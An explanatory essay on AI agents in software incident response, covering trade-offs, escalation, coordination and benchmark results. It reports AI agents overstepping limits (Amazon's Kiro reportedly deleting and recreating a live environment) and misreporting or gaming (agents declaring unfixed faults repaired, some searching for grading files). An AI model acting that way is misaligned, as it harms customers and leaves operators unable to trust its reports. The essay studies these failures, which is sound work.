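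A keyword search will miss some cases. GitHub's analysis, for example, never uses the word "sacrifice" and spells "trade-offs" with a hyphen. But the gap is large, and it suggests that public reports often record what the engineers turned off without explaining why that was the right choice.

Maguire and Nash did find a few explanations. During an outage in February 2022, the messaging company Slack limited how many people could start its app. People trying to start it probably couldn't connect, but users who were already connected could expect nearly normal service. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, restored live data before historical data in March 2023, because customers need current alerts more than old records. It also decided that live data somebody was watching mattered more than the rest, and planned to build this order into how its systems run when degraded, which could turn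 a judgement made during an incident into a written rule.

Maguire and Nash studied the reasoning behind such decisions using a vignette, a short scenario in which participants have to decide what to do. A company discovers that some of its services are still using unredacted information after a change in the law has made this illegal, and the problem later becomes public. At each stage, Maguire and Nash asked the 27 participants what they would consider and whom they would involve. The participants were mostly engineers without management duties, along with some managers and a few senior leaders.

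Participants at every level thought about how the failure worked and how it affected the system and customers. They also worried about reputation and economic loss, rather than leaving the business side to management. One participant, worried about personal liability, said that "nobody prepares you for it when they add you to the pager rotation".

Early in the story, participants favoured a quick patch to limit the damage. Later, they were willing to consider replacing the illegal data with artificial data, or paying fines for a while and reporting the violations to regulators. Their concern also shifted from direct financial loss towards the company's reputation. However, most participants considered the incident serious because it broke the law, and the publicity made less difference to them.

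The study shows what a few dozen people say they would weigh, but not whether they would decide well. The participants volunteered, reported their own seniority and faced no real outage. Maguire and Nash also suspect that the length of the exercise discouraged senior leaders from taking part, and those leaders may know most about contracts and legal exposure.

Engineers may learn to weigh harm to the business mainly through experience. Maguire and Hebert (2025) argue in *Navigating Tradeoffs in Software Failures* that the industry puts very little emphasis on teaching people to recognise and assess trade-offs, a skill they examine using a simulated incident. If they are right, companies that want agents to make these decisions have little human training material to adapt.

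### Should a responder act now or wait?

Many of these decisions involve simple arithmetic. Suppose a payroll company's database is failing, and an engineer could switch to a standby copy. The switch takes five minutes and might make things worse. Investigating for 20 minutes first would make the switch safer, but the outage would continue during the investigation.

Let L be the loss per minute, w the minutes spent waiting, p the chance that an immediate switch goes wrong, and q the smaller chance after investigation. C is the extra cost if it does go wrong. The expected losses are:

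Switch now: 5L + pC

Wait: (5 + w)L + qC

Switching now is better when wL, the cost of waiting w minutes, is greater than (p − q)C, the expected loss that waiting avoids. The numbers that follow are invented. The outage costs $500 a minute (L). An immediate switch has a 10% chance of going wrong (p), and investigating first reduces this to 2% (q). On an ordinary afternoon, a failed switch would cost another $50,000 (C).

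With these numbers, the expected loss is $2,500 + $5,000 = $7,500 for switching now and $12,500 + $1,000 = $13,500 for waiting, so the engineer should switch. The estimates can be rough, because waiting is better only if the chance of an immediate failure is above 22%.

Now suppose a payroll run is in progress, and a failed switch could pay thousands of people twice or not at all, which raises C to $500,000. Or suppose the same run must also reach the bank within 15 minutes, so waiting would certainly miss the deadline and cost $500,000.

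| What is happening at the company | Expected loss, switch now | Expected loss, wait | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | $7,500 | $13,500 | Switch now |
| Payroll run in progress, deadline far off | $52,500 | $22,500 | Wait |
| Payroll run due at the bank in 15 minutes | $52,500 | $512,500 | Switch now |

The database graphs could look the same in all three cases. An agent can do this calculation easily, but without information about the payroll run or the bank's deadline, it will give the same answer every time.

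Some of the inputs are usually on record. A shop can estimate L from its sales per minute, and a company that often switches databases can estimate p from past attempts. SNAFUcatchers found that responders already think about p in roughly this way, judging an action much riskier when they don't know the cause of the problem.

Other records are less useful than they look. GitHub tested its restoration procedure at least daily, but it had never had to rebuild an entire group of databases from backup, and its forecast was still wrong by hours. A payroll company that charges monthly may lose no revenue during an outage, so an estimate of L from its sales data would be near zero even while customers were deciding to leave.

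C is the input most likely to depend on what people know. The penalty for missing a deadline may be in a contract that only the legal department reads. The marketing team knows that a product launch is at noon, and an account manager knows that one customer is about to decide whether to renew. A company could put each of these pieces of unwritten or group knowledge in a file for the agent. It is harder to predict which ones will matter in a future incident, though an agent could ask whether anything critical is due that day.

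Calculating expected loss also means giving every outcome a monetary value, which responders don't always accept. One of Maguire and Nash's participants would have considered paying fines for a time, whereas someone else might insist on obeying the law no matter how much breaking it would save. A company has to choose between these approaches before an agent can apply either.

### What a measure of impact leaves out

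Benchmarks need a measure of harm that software can calculate without knowing any of this. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, which tests agents on live copies of sample applications, define service degradation as:

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} r(t) dt

At time t, e is the fraction of requests that fail, ℓ is the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and r (q in the paper) is the number of requests arriving per second. Adding e and ℓ gives the share of requests that fail or are slow, which the formula caps at 1. Multiplying this share by r and summing over time gives roughly the total number of such requests.

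Tian and colleagues then divide the agent's D by the D of an identical run with no intervention. If 240 requests go badly without an agent and 120 go badly with one, the result is 50%. If 300 go badly with the agent, the result is 125%, and users would have been better off without it. This comparison can reveal harm done by the agent's own repairs, which some of the agents in the benchmark caused.

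But D counts every request equally. Suppose the payroll company receives 20 requests a second, and 10% of them fail for ten minutes. D is 0.1 × 20 × 600 = 1,200, whether the failed requests are for employees' profile pictures on a Tuesday or from employers submitting their payrolls on a Friday, just before the bank's deadline. The Friday failures could mean that thousands of people are not paid before the weekend.

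D also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a request that quickly returns old or false information counts as a success. If GitHub's engineers had gone straight back to the East Coast and abandoned the newer writes, pages might have loaded normally much sooner. That option would then have scored better on D, although the engineers rejected it to protect their customers' data. The delayed webhooks would not have counted either, because D covers only requests arriving at the application's entry point.

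The score can also understate harm. If customers give up and leave, r falls and D grows more slowly, even though the business is losing them. A payroll job that runs at night may send so few requests that its complete failure would barely raise the score.

The benchmark's traffic is artificial and nobody's pay depends on it, so these omissions matter less there than they would if a company used the same formula to train an agent or decide how much to trust it. The company could give each kind of request its own weight, but somebody would have to set the weights and change them when a deadline approached.

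### Google's attempt to take context into account

Google assesses the possible harm before an agent acts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a real-time risk evaluation that considers each proposed action under current conditions, such as deployments under way, the state of the error budget, other active incidents and the time of day. An error budget is the amount of failure a service can have before it misses its reliability target.

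One action in the evaluation is draining a cell, which means removing a group of servers from the system that distributes traffic. This is usually low-risk because other servers can take over, but during a region's busiest hours they may not have enough spare capacity. Google's control system checks the available capacity before a drain starts and limits how quickly such actions can follow one another, whether an agent or a person requests them.

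This goes beyond D, since the same action can be acceptable at one moment and too dangerous at another. It would also have addressed part of GitHub's problem, where recovery slowed as people started work. But the four conditions are mostly facts that Google's systems already record. Time of day can stand in for traffic, and an error budget reflects how reliable the company has decided a service should be. Neither would show that a quiet service is about to process a payroll unless somebody had recorded it.

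Google also learns about harm from the people who suffer it. Its Detectr system uses a language model to read support requests, forum posts and social media, and groups complaints that seem to describe the same outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat the number of related complaints as a sign of severity, since people rarely complain without a reason. In many outages, Detectr has raised the first alert. However, customers can report only the harm they have noticed, so employees who are due to be paid on Friday have no reason to complain before then, even if their salaries will be late.

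### When an agent's own action does the damage

In December 2025, a service for tracking customers' cloud costs went down in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes. According to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary for Reuters, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

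Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited and says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected its cloud business. After later reports of outages at its online shop, Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

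The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon sells the tool, so neither account is conclusive. The two accounts are also compatible. Excessive access can explain how Kiro was able to delete a live environment, but not why it would do so, and Amazon's statement doesn't address that question.

Deleting and rebuilding an environment is often a sensible way to fix a fault on a test system that nobody depends on. On a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. An experienced engineer would probably check who was using the environment before deleting it. It is unclear from either account whether Kiro lacked that information or had it and failed to use it.

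Duration is also a poor measure of harm. If the outage lasted 13 hours, as reported, and Amazon's account of its customers is right, nobody contacted the company about it. A 15-minute outage of a payroll system could do more harm. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second engineer can ask who depends on a system before anyone deletes it.

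## When do responders call for help, and do agents know when to?

Amazon's peer review brings in a second engineer whether or not the first wants help, but during an incident responders often have to decide for themselves whether to call somebody. Laura Maguire's talk *How Many Is Too Much?* lists thoughts that diagrams of the response process leave out. One responder isn't sure whether the problem is an incident, but thinks "Anuj would know". Another wants to fetch Sarah, who is better at the job. A third suspects they need help but doesn't want to wake a colleague until they are certain.

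Escalation takes at least four judgements. Responders have to recognize that they can't solve a problem themselves, know who could, choose when to interrupt that person, and decide what that person needs to know to help. An agent has to make the same judgements unless its designers make them in advance.

### Being stuck without noticing it

A responder who needs help may not realise it. *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on how experts fail in fields such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power, explains how people become fixated on their first assessment. That assessment is usually reasonable given the partial evidence available at the time, but people then miss or explain away new evidence that could have made them reconsider.

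The book describes three patterns that De Keyser and Woods identified in 1990. In "everything but that", people jump from one action to another and consider many explanations, but never the right one. In "this and nothing else", they repeat an action or recheck the same data, often aware that it isn't working. In "everything is O.K.", they discount signs that something is wrong.

Fixation is more likely when early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer and the cues for the right answer are weaker and come later. The broken cache at Anthropic, which Claude mistook for a rise in demand, is arguably an example. *Behind Human Error* attributes such mistakes to applying a usually reliable method to a problem it doesn't suit, rather than to missing knowledge. If so, adding facts to a runbook may not prevent them.

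Responders can't drop an explanation every time a reading contradicts it, though. Some readings are false alarms, and people who investigate each one never form a coherent explanation of the incident. It is also easy to decide afterwards which cue they should have noticed.

In the cases the book reviews, people usually needed someone with a fresh point of view to break their fixation. The people who most need to escalate may therefore have trouble recognizing that they should, and a colleague who asks an awkward question can help more than another hour of searching.

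### Finding the right team

Knowing whom to ask is often group knowledge, and large companies get it wrong surprisingly often. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) studied incident reports from 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype, with more than 20,000 teams involved. When an incident began, the system phoned a set of on-call engineers. They usually couldn't find the cause quickly, so they sent the report to the team they thought was responsible. If that team decided the problem belonged elsewhere, it could send the report to another team.

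Teams reassigned between 4.11% and 91.58% of reports at least once, depending on the service. Half of the services had rates below 10%, but five had rates above 40%. Reassignment made triage take about ten times as long on average, measured from the report's creation until it reached the right team.

The five services with the highest reassignment rates had the smallest increases, all below 2.4 times, while the two with the lowest rates had increases of about 24 times. Perhaps the first team in the high-rate services routinely passes reports on quickly. If so, a high reassignment rate doesn't necessarily mean that escalation works badly, and a rare mistake may do more harm because nobody expects it.

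Chen and colleagues also broke down the averages by severity, where 0 is the most severe.

| Severity | Reports reassigned | Increase in triage time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.39% | 15.17 times |
| 1 | 41.42% | 11.40 times |
| 2 | 27.82% | 7.15 times |
| 3 | 26.25% | 7.51 times |
| 4 | 14.81% | 27.09 times |

Except at severity level 0, more severe incidents were more likely to go to the wrong team. At level 0, Microsoft may have called in so many people that nobody had to choose a single team, although the study doesn't establish this. Incidents with confusing symptoms are more likely to go to the wrong team and also take longer to reach the right one, so the wrong assignment may not have caused all of the measured delay.

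The researchers then took six automated methods designed to assign bug reports to programmers and tested them on reports from ten of the services. The methods found the right team for 32% to 71% of all reports, but for only 17% to 52% of those that people had first sent to the wrong team. Today's language models may do much better, but the drop suggests that the reports engineers misroute often lack the information needed to place them. An agent that only reads the report would have the same problem, while one that can query several teams' telemetry could look for the missing information. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend using monitoring data and comparing reports filed at about the same time, since a single fault can set off many alarms.

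### What it costs to bring someone in

Calling for help takes effort even when responders know whom to call. *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) describes an outage that began with a user asking about 502 errors, which mean that one server got a bad response from another. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. Within seven minutes, they had proposed eight hypotheses and ruled out five. By the tenth minute, ten people were working on the problem, and they had contacted the support teams of three other services and updated a channel of 4,700 users.

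Each additional person can speed up the diagnosis, but recruiting them takes time. Somebody has to notice that the group is short of a skill, find out who has it and is available, contact them and wait for an answer. Meanwhile, the responders may slow their own work so that the newcomer can join in. They also have to prepare an update, grant access to tools and sort out problems with the audio. These tasks aren't hard on a quiet afternoon, but during a severe outage they distract the few people who are also working on the repair.

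Calls for help are hard to time. Calling early may wake an expert for nothing, but a responder who waits until the need is obvious has less attention to spare for a briefing, and the expert arrives when the group needs urgent action. Maguire notes that specialists with scarce skills often join late.

Many companies try to limit the effort of coordination by appointing an incident commander, who directs the others and makes the main decisions. Maguire argues that this suits routine incidents but can slow down exceptional ones. Commanders have to follow the technical details to anticipate what comes next, and this leaves them less time to direct people. If they concentrate on directing people, they fall behind on what is happening in the incident.

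Over three years of doctoral research, described in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire (2020) examined 62 cases at four organisations, ranging from minor disruptions to outages that could have put a company out of business. She found that incident command could be counterproductive and that responders coped by constantly changing how they coordinated. They took over some of the commander's tasks, recruited one another and acted without waiting for instructions. She concluded that the commander should be one role among several. Case studies like these can show how a commander becomes a bottleneck, but not how often that happens or how long the same outages would have lasted without a commander.

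Responders also move into private channels. *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response*, an early account of the research, notes that several hundred people may watch a single chat. Watching lets them anticipate when the responders will need them, but the crowd can become so distracting that the core group leaves, and the rest then lose track of the diagnosis. Maguire says postmortems often treat these private channels as a breach of procedure, and companies try to block them, even though responders use them to get difficult work done. An agent that reads only the official channel also misses what responders say in the private ones.

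### Bringing a newcomer up to date

A newcomer to an incident needs common ground, meaning a shared understanding of the incident's state, who is doing what, and why. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with two anaesthetists. The senior one returned to an operating room, saw on the monitors that the patient's heart was beating fast and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic." The junior one replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic" (too slow). The senior anaesthetist understood from this that the heart had slowed dangerously and that the fast rate was a side effect of his colleague's treatment, so they could start looking for the cause of the original problem at once.

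Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what people knew beforehand, what has happened since they began working together, and the current state of the work. People who join late lack the second. They can see the graphs but don't know that someone restarted the database 20 minutes ago or that the group has already ruled out the network.

An agent could supply much of this. Maguire complains that newcomers must scroll through a long chat to find the decisions that matter, and a language model can summarise that chat in seconds. But Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process in which people test and repair their beliefs about what the others understand. A summary is therefore only a start, and it goes out of date as soon as somebody acts.

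NASA's space shuttle controllers had a less disruptive method. According to Maguire, off-duty staff could listen in before they joined, so they arrived informed and took little time from those at work. An agent can listen to every incident from the beginning, which would bore a person, so it may be easier to brief. It is less likely to know what colleagues have learned about one another over the years, such as who sounds calm even when things are going badly.

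People who work together also have an agreement, usually unspoken, that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. They try to make their actions predictable, repair misunderstandings and tell the others if they are leaving the joint task. In one of the paper's examples, a driver follows another driver home because he doesn't know the way. The driver in front has to slow down for him and tell him if she decides to go somewhere else.

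A remediation agent that restarts a server without telling anyone breaks this agreement, even if the restart is a good idea. Other responders may mistake the resulting change in the graphs for a clue. Google's check for other actions under way prevents some conflicts, but people can't learn from it why the agent acted.

### Will agents always need a team?

In February 2026, the engineer Lorin Hochstein, who writes Surfing Complexity, argued that better diagnosis would not free agents from these problems. His argument has five steps:

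1. Any single agent, human or artificial, will sometimes fixate.
2. A company has to recover from every incident, including the ones where this happens.
3. It will therefore eventually need several responders with different perspectives.
4. Several responders have to coordinate and maintain common ground.
5. As far as he knew, no product did this work.

Hochstein's claim that agents will fixate is an extrapolation. He has seen coding agents persist with a hopeless approach, and he reasons that if intelligent people fixate, intelligent software will too. He expects agents to improve but never to escape the problem completely. That is plausible, but an agent, unlike a person, can start again with none of its earlier reasoning in view. Restarting may give it a fresh perspective without a colleague, though the company still needs something to trigger the restart.

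An agent can sometimes end an outage without diagnosing it correctly, for example by rolling back a release. Hochstein's argument shows at most that a single agent will sometimes fail, not that it will fail often. If it fails once in a thousand incidents, most incidents wouldn't need a team, but the exceptions would probably include the longest and most harmful outages.

To counter fixation, *Behind Human Error* recommends adding someone with a different background or having team members form their views separately. But a group can also fixate. Surfing Complexity's *Fixation* (2025) discusses the official review of the police response to the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Officers spent more than 40 minutes searching for keys to interior doors, which partly explains why they took so long to enter the classrooms. The review concluded that the door they eventually opened was probably unlocked.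 Having more people there didn't help because they shared the assumption that it was locked.

Hochstein accepts that the team could consist partly or wholly of AI agents. They could check one another's reasoning or investigate different explanations at the same time, as Google's AI Operator already does within one incident. The difficulty is that copies of the same model may have the same blind spots. If so, the chance that all n copies fail is

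P = s + (1 − s)uⁿ

s is the fraction of incidents in which a shared blind spot makes every copy of the agent fail, and u is the chance that a copy fails independently in the remaining incidents. Suppose both are 5%. One copy then fails in 9.75% of incidents, three copies all fail in 5.01%, and a hundred all fail in 5%. If the same 9.75% came entirely from independent mistakes, three copies would all fail in fewer than one incident in a thousand. The real values are unknown, and these calculations assume that somebody recognises the right answer when one copy finds it.

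Claude gave Palcuie the same wrong explanation of the cache problem each time he asked, which suggests that s is not zero. A different model might not have made the same mistake, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Hochstein describes another way to create variety, drawn from research on software reviews, in which one reviewer reads a document as a user, another as a designer and another as a tester. Giving agents such roles could help if they fail because they all approach the problem the same way, but it won't supply a fact that none of them has.

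Calling in more responders doesn't necessarily supply the missing information. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* describes a 2 a.m. conference call with eight vendors, each with a dashboard showing that its own part was healthy. The cause was visible only in network data from a subcontractor, which nobody had connected to their monitoring. A team of eight agents, each with one vendor's data, would presumably have been just as stuck.

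How much coordination agents need depends on what they do. If three agents only read logs and send their conclusions to a fourth, they are working in parallel, and Klein and colleagues would not call this joint activity. Once they can change the system, they have to take account of one another. A reader of Hochstein's post describes how an agent could make a change, someone who doesn't know about it could reverse it, and the agent could then make it again.

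### Agents that take command

Companies have begun to offer the product that Hochstein couldn't find. One of his readers replied in February that Vibranium Labs was building an agent to coordinate incidents. Stevens reports that NeuBird says its Incident Command agent combines frontier models with a continuously updated map of the dependencies between a customer's services.

NeuBird's president also says that one customer had a Slack channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. An agent that could spare most of them the interruption would solve a real problem. The company claims the agent can also cut the rollout of a security patch from a week to seconds, but that claim is about automating a procedure rather than coordinating people.

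AWS's Constellations feature links the agents of different teams. Its product page quotes an engineer at the bank Capital One, where one customer login touches hundreds of components managed by many teams. The engineer says Constellations coordinates the teams' response and helps them find the root cause faster. A customer's endorsement is better evidence than a vendor's description, but AWS chose the quotation, and it contains no measurements.

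Hochstein's last step no longer describes what is on sale, but these products don't yet show that an agent can do the job as he defines it. He wants an agent that notices when responders are struggling, works out what each of them believes and steps in without being asked. A map of services can help identify which team to call, and so could reduce the misdirected reports that Chen and colleagues counted, but it doesn't show that two engineers on the call mean different things by "the database".

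An agent in command might also avoid the bottleneck Maguire describes, because it can follow many conversations at once, but it might create a new one if people have to keep explaining to it what they are doing. Maguire pointed out in 2019 that when people coordinate with software, they put in most of the effort, since they have to configure it, maintain it and work around its limits. A fair test would compare similar incidents with human and AI commanders, and measure both the length of the outage and the time responders spend on the agent.

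### Do agents know when they don't know?

An agent can call for help at the right moment only if it, or the software around it, gets a signal that it is failing. The evidence from incident work is mixed. The agent at Kiro reported two possible causes instead of choosing one, as a careful colleague would. But Palcuie had to stop Claude from presenting three candidates as a settled root cause, and the coding agent in *PRAXIS* showed no sign of noticing that it lacked information.

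A CNCF article describes an event in Bengaluru where experienced engineers told stories of agents that "confidently fix the wrong thing". According to the article, agents with fragmented information produce plausible errors that reviewers are likely to miss. This is one practitioner's report of a day's conversations, so it shows that engineers worry about the problem but not how common it is.

A company could measure the problem by an agent's guessing rate, which is how often the agent, when it can't solve an incident, gives a wrong diagnosis instead of reporting that it couldn't find the cause. Suppose an agent could correctly diagnose 80 incidents out of 100. With a guessing rate of 50%, it would give a wrong diagnosis for 10 of the other 20 and hand over the remaining 10. An engineer would then receive 90 diagnoses, one in nine of them wrong. With a guessing rate of 5%, one in 81 would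 be wrong.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to show that an agent escalates well. An agent could reach 0% by handing over every incident it fails to solve and many it could have solved, but it would wake people constantly. A company needs to know both how often the agent keeps incidents it can't solve and how often it hands over ones it could have solved.

Rules can trigger a call for help even when an agent doesn't recognize that it needs one. AI Operator's operating limits already trigger some handovers, and a company can also set a deadline after which the agent must call somebody, however confident it is. Such rules work best for the fixation De Keyser and Woods called "this and nothing else", because software can count repeated queries and failed repairs, but they work badly for "everything is O.K.", where the agent sees no problem and takes no action to count.

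CNCF recommends keeping a record of what an agent saw, which hypotheses it rejected, what it did and what happened next. The person who takes over from the agent can then avoid repeating its work. But a persuasive record may pass on the agent's fixation, so it could help to have that person look at the graphs before reading it.

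## How much of the agents' failure is due to missing knowledge?

An agent that repairs the wrong thing may lack knowledge that an experienced engineer has. It may also have run out of time, lacked access to the right logs, or relied on a weak model. Benchmarks can help separate these explanations because their designers control the faults, the tools and the time limit.

### Sixty overlapping faults in an hour

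SRE-Marathon, the September 2026 benchmark whose measure of service degradation came up earlier, comes closest to a very bad day on call. Tian and colleagues run three sample applications of 11 to 41 services under artificial traffic. Their software introduces about sixty faults into an application over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold. On average, about six faults are active at once, and the peak is 10 or 11. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the software removes it.

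The faults come from a catalogue of 700 and roughly follow the mix of causes that an earlier study found in severe incidents at a large cloud service. Many are plausible code changes that pass the automated tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything under a dollar.

Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. It sees a growing list of alerts and has to work out which ones belong together. It has 19 tools for tasks such as reading telemetry and source code, restarting services, rolling back releases and writing patches. Every 120 seconds it gets a turn of at most 110 seconds, and it can keep notes between turns.

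Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, one of which uses no language model. They ran the other nine on both Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They limited spending to less than $8 a run and chose inexpensive models, neither of which is among the most capable available.

The score rewards three steps in order:

Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

The sum covers all N faults in the run. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent links it to the right alerts, b is 1 if the agent names the faulty service and the exact code or setting responsible, and c is 1 if the agent's repair works before the software removes the fault. Each is 0 otherwise. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole environment, d is 1 and the score is halved, though no agent attempted one.

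In one run, the checkout service received a faulty image tag, the label that determines which version of a program to load. Keep-agent, a method that combines an open-source alert manager with a language model, grouped the alerts, named the cause and rolled the service back about three minutes after the fault began. The service recovered two minutes before the time limit. All three values were therefore 1, so the fault's score was (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, or about 1.7 points in a run of sixty faults. If the rollback had come too late, c would have been 0 and the score would have been 2/3.

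In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety controls rejected. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

Keep-agent, using Kimi, had the best overall score, 41.3 out of 100. Runbook, the method without a language model, came second with 33.5. It follows a fixed table of responses, such as a rollback when errors rise and a restart when part of a service fails. An agent could score 33.3 just by linking every fault to its alerts, so even these scores don't mean the methods repaired much. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and only Keep-agent completed all three steps for any fault.

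Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model made service degradation worse than having no agent. The worst result was 150.5% of the no-agent level, from Kimi using RAG, a method that retrieves telemetry and plans repairs in a single model call. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method reduced degradation to 93.5%. Some of this variation is probably chance. One method never acted, yet degradation with Kimi was 92.8% of the no-agent level. Another method took only five actions in three runs, and degradation was 124.3%.

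### Agents do better with fewer faults and more time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems one at a time, with up to 30 minutes for each. Most problems contain a single fault. The best diagnosis rate was 72.6% and the best mitigation rate was 78.5%, achieved by different agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5 mitigated 40.4% of the failures, but in SRE-Marathon no method using Kimi repaired more than 2.3%. The model is the same, so most of the drop must come from the differences between the tests.

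SREGym's results also depend heavily on the kind of failure. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of runs on problems from older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% of runs on 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors. The second figure is rough, since Claude Code's success rate on the same 13 problems rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances.

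*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 20 tasks, each with one to three faults and a one-hour limit. The applications were an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. To pass, an agent had to restore the service while traffic continued, without damaging data or changing settings outside the task. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger. Averaged over all reasoning-effort levels, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The best configuration passed 64.3%.

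Agents scored higher still on *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gives partial credit on 12 tasks, usually with a 30-minute limit. The 18 combinations of agent and model averaged between 45.5% and 89.2%. Claude Code with Fable 5 had the highest average and completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Overall, the agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the repair had worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. All the clean-up checks came from two tasks.

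### Five explanations for the failures

At least five explanations could account for these failures, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Agents run out of time, and do better with longer limits or fewer faults at once |
| Missing access to data | Agents fail when important telemetry is unavailable, and succeed once they have it |
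| Poor choice of actions | Agents find the cause but choose a repair that doesn't work, doesn't last or does harm |
| A weak model | A stronger model does better with the same tools and instructions |
| Missing tacit knowledge | Strong models with enough time and data still fail, and do better once they have what an expert knows |

#### Too little time

Lack of time probably explains much of the failure in SRE-Marathon. Tian and colleagues ran lighter tests with ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct repaired 50% of the faults when there were five in a run and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Faults in the lighter tests also stayed until the end of the run, so ReAct had longer to repair each one. Other conditions differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of faults.

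Experienced people would probably struggle with these limits too. The Etsy engineers took half an hour to find the cause of one outage, and the exemplary response at Google took just under 20 minutes. Every fault in SRE-Marathon is set to disappear within 12 minutes. Tian and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell from the test how far agents fall short of experts.

Time matters less in Incident-Arena. Agents typically took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes, and they ran out of time or steps in only 325 of 3,000 trials. For the eight models with five levels of reasoning effort, the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest level and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the cost more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception because it never finished nearly a third of the trials it failed.

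Longer investigations don't reliably improve diagnosis either. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on a test using recorded incidents, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%.

#### Missing access to data

Agents often fail even with plenty of data. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* gives agents 50 gigabytes of telemetry from an application with 19 services, and the best models identified the root cause only 25% of the time. Traversal develops its own agents for this work, so it has some interest in showing that general models struggle.

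More data can make an agent perform worse. Datadog found that an early version of its agent gradually deteriorated as it gathered more telemetry, because the model had to summarise all of it at once. Clark and colleagues describe agents that pursued the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent then found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

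Missing data therefore explains few of the failures in these tests. It may explain many more in real companies, where the key record can belong to a subcontractor or another team. Benchmark designers mostly remove this problem by giving the agent access to the telemetry.

#### Poor choice of actions

Agents often work on the right part of the system without repairing it. ReAct took 46 actions in its three full SRE-Marathon runs with Kimi, and 44 targeted a service with a real fault that the agent never repaired. In SREGym, agents failed to mitigate 11% to 32% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. They still mitigated 22% to 62% of those they had misdiagnosed, either because a standard remedy suited the symptoms or because they noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else.

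In 1,638 Incident-Arena trials, agents made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of these still failed. In about half of the 672, the agent declared the system repaired before it had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often by spoiling a repair it had already made. Agents that left the system alone after making the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing things.

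Fu and colleagues also built an unsolvable task, in which a database fault returned about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time because a single test had happened to succeed before the fault came back.

A poor choice can also result from missing knowledge. An experienced responder waits for the backlog to clear because they have seen services fail again after an apparent recovery. An agent that stops too early may be unable to recognize a false recovery, or it may know the rule and not follow it, and the benchmark records the same failure in either case.

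#### A weak model

A better model often makes a large difference. Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, mitigated 78.5% of the failures in SREGym with Sonnet 4.6 and 40.4% with Kimi K2.5. In InfraBench, Claude Code's average rose from 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 to 89.2% with Fable 5. SRE-Marathon's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would do under the same conditions.

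The stronger model doesn't do better on every task, though. On one Incident-Arena task with three faults, Opus 5.5 passed 87% of its trials and GPT-6 Astra passed none. On another, GPT-6 Astra passed every trial and Opus 5.5 passed none. The failing model can't have lacked a fact that only a person could supply, because the other model passed without one. The results also suggest that a team of agents using different models could solve some tasks that one model alone would fail.

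#### Missing tacit knowledge

Two InfraBench tasks show how a lack of skill can differ from a lack of local knowledge. In the first, an agent has to recover a database whose latest changes are in a separate log. Opening the database can destroy the part of the log the agent needs, so a careful administrator copies it first. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. The other five averaged a perfect score on the task, and all ranked in the top six overall. Stronger models seem to have learned this precaution, or to be able to work it out, without notes from an expert. Some agents searched for the grading files on this task, but a review of the logs flagged only one of the five successful combinations for doing so on any task.

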